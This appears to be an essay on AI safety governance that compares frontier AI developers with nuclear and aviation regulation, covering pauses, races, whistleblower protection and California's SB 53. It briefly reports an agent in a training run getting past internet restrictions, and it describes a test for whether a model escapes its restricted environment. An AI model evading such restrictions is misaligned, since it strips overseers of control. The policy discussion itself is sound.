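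Voluntary pauses show that a company can stop, but not that it will stop for long enough. OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself when to restart. Its largest run resumed on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. By contrast, the NRC decided when the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was ready to restart.

Pauses may also become more expensive. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $1.6 billion every two weeks, whether or not the company is training anything. A one-gigawatt reactor that stands idle for two weeks loses about $13 million in sales. The comparison exaggerates the cost of a training pause, because most of Anthropic's computers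 could keep serving customers, but either amount would be large enough for shareholders to notice.

Some writers think competition could lead the companies to cooperate. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj borrows the language of INPO's history and calls AI firms hostages of one another, meaning that one reckless firm may push the others to follow it. Nuclear utilities faced a different problem, since each could suffer for another's accident. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to want rules for everybody, but also a reason not to follow such rules until they exist.

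Hatz also describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in the model. A better safety culture at one developer could raise the risk in the same way if its managers treated it as a reason to go faster.

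Binding rules would reduce the competitive pressure on developers, because everyone covered would have to stop for the same reasons. They wouldn't end it, because they would bind only the companies within reach of the government that wrote them, and many of the leading open models come from China. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that the American companies' views on safety are often genuine, but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable. A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it, but their profit is a reason to let someone else write it.

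### Are reactors the wrong comparison?

Some critics reject nuclear lessons for AI altogether. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy. She quotes two experts who found that the public release of a powerful general-purpose technology has "no comparable analog" in nuclear weapons. Hatz collects other objections: AI has thousands of uses where a bomb has one, software is hard to detect, private companies lead the work, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

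Most of these objections concern weapons and treaties. Kierans and colleagues reply by comparing AI with civilian power stations, where a company runs a useful technology that can go catastrophically wrong by accident. The speed of AI development and software's lack of a fixed site remain problems for this comparison. How much they matter depends on the practice. Assessors can interview frightened employees at a software company as well as at a steel pipe maker, but an inspector who walks round a data centre will learn very little about the model running in it.

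Hatz defends such comparisons by arguing that they can be useful even where they break down, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since every difference becomes a benefit. Hatz also found the research on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic. That research should be more specific about what would count as a failure.

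### Did nuclear regulation cost more than it saved?

The three premises could all be true and the conclusion still false if the practices do more harm than good. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), Jack Devanney blames regulation for making American reactors too expensive to build. NRC rules require plants to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable. Devanney argues that this requirement has no natural limit, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper, plants can afford another precaution.

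The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and coal supplied much of the electricity that new reactors could have generated. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. If they are right, regulation that prevented reactors from being built also led to deaths. One forum critic goes further and calls nearly all nuclear safety strategies symbolic and a product of unfounded fear.

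Regulation explains only part of the rise in American nuclear construction costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising labour, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that increase.

The objection also applies much more to rules for building reactors than to attention to culture. An inspection like the one at Palisades is cheap next to a new containment building. American reactors went from running at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, the same decades in which INPO and the NRC were pressing operators hardest on how they ran their plants. Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply, which gave the plants more power to sell. This does not prove that the pressure paid for itself, but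 output rose while it was applied.

Delaying AI would mean that some medicines or scientific results arrive later. Londono wants rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Requiring approval for every release could easily become the AI version of Devanney's ratchet, but protecting whistleblowers or interviewing staff seems very unlikely to. How much delay the public should accept depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Robinson believes that an irreversible loss of control would be far worse than any single meltdown, and if he is right, even a small probability would justify a good deal of delay.

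### One bad test, three workplaces

Suppose an engineer runs a safety test and records a pass. Three days later, on the evening before a reactor restart or a model launch, she realises that she used the wrong settings and the result is invalid. Nobody else has noticed, and repeating the test will take two days.

At an American reactor, a worker finds that she made a mistake while testing an emergency cooling pump. She writes a condition report, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require the company to correct the problem. The plant's licence generally forbids it to enter the operating mode that needs the pump until a valid test shows that the pump works. The shift manager holds a personal NRC licence and would put it at risk by ignoring her. If he tells her to keep quiet, she can go to the NRC's resident inspector, who has an office at the plant. Federal law protects her for reporting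 the problem, but the company may still discipline her for the mistake if it would have punished anyone else who made it. The delay costs the plant about $1.9 million in sales.

Suppose a mechanic at an American airline misreads the manual while repairing a system that warns pilots of an approaching stall. She signs off the work under her own certificate, then realises her mistake before the aircraft is due to fly the next morning. She tells her supervisor, and the airline uses a different aircraft, because it cannot lawfully fly one that it knows is not airworthy. She then reports the mistake to the airline's safety action programme, if it has one for mechanics. If the programme's committee accepts the report, neither the FAA nor the airline will use it against her. EU law would give her similar protection at a European airline. Such reports can help the airline find out whether other mechanics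 have misread the same page.

An employee at an AI developer in California tests whether a new model tries to break out of its restricted environment, then finds that her settings had switched off part of the logging, so the test could not have recorded an escape. She tells her manager. Whether the law is now on her side depends partly on what the company has published. If its safety framework promises this test, launching without it would breach SB 53. If the framework promises only to "assess relevant risks", the company could argue that it has done so. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, so the company would be rash to publish the result as a pass after she has reported the flaw.

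No official has to approve the launch of a frontier model, and none of the people deciding on it holds a licence that the state could take away. At OpenAI, an internal safety group could recommend a delay, but the company's leaders could reject the recommendation. If the developer sells in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it must send the AI Office a report on the model, but the AI Office will know only what the report contains about how the model was tested.

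SB 53 covers the engineer because her job is to assess risk, but it does not protect her from being dismissed for her mistake. If the company dismissed her, it would have to prove that her report was not the reason, and it could cite the error she admitted. Taking the test logs to an outsider would be even riskier. Bot Mutiny cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

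Her manager may well postpone the launch, and the public would then be as safe as in the reactor case. But because no incident has occurred, the company doesn't have to report the mistake. An engineer at another developer, using the same logging tool, could make the same one the following month.
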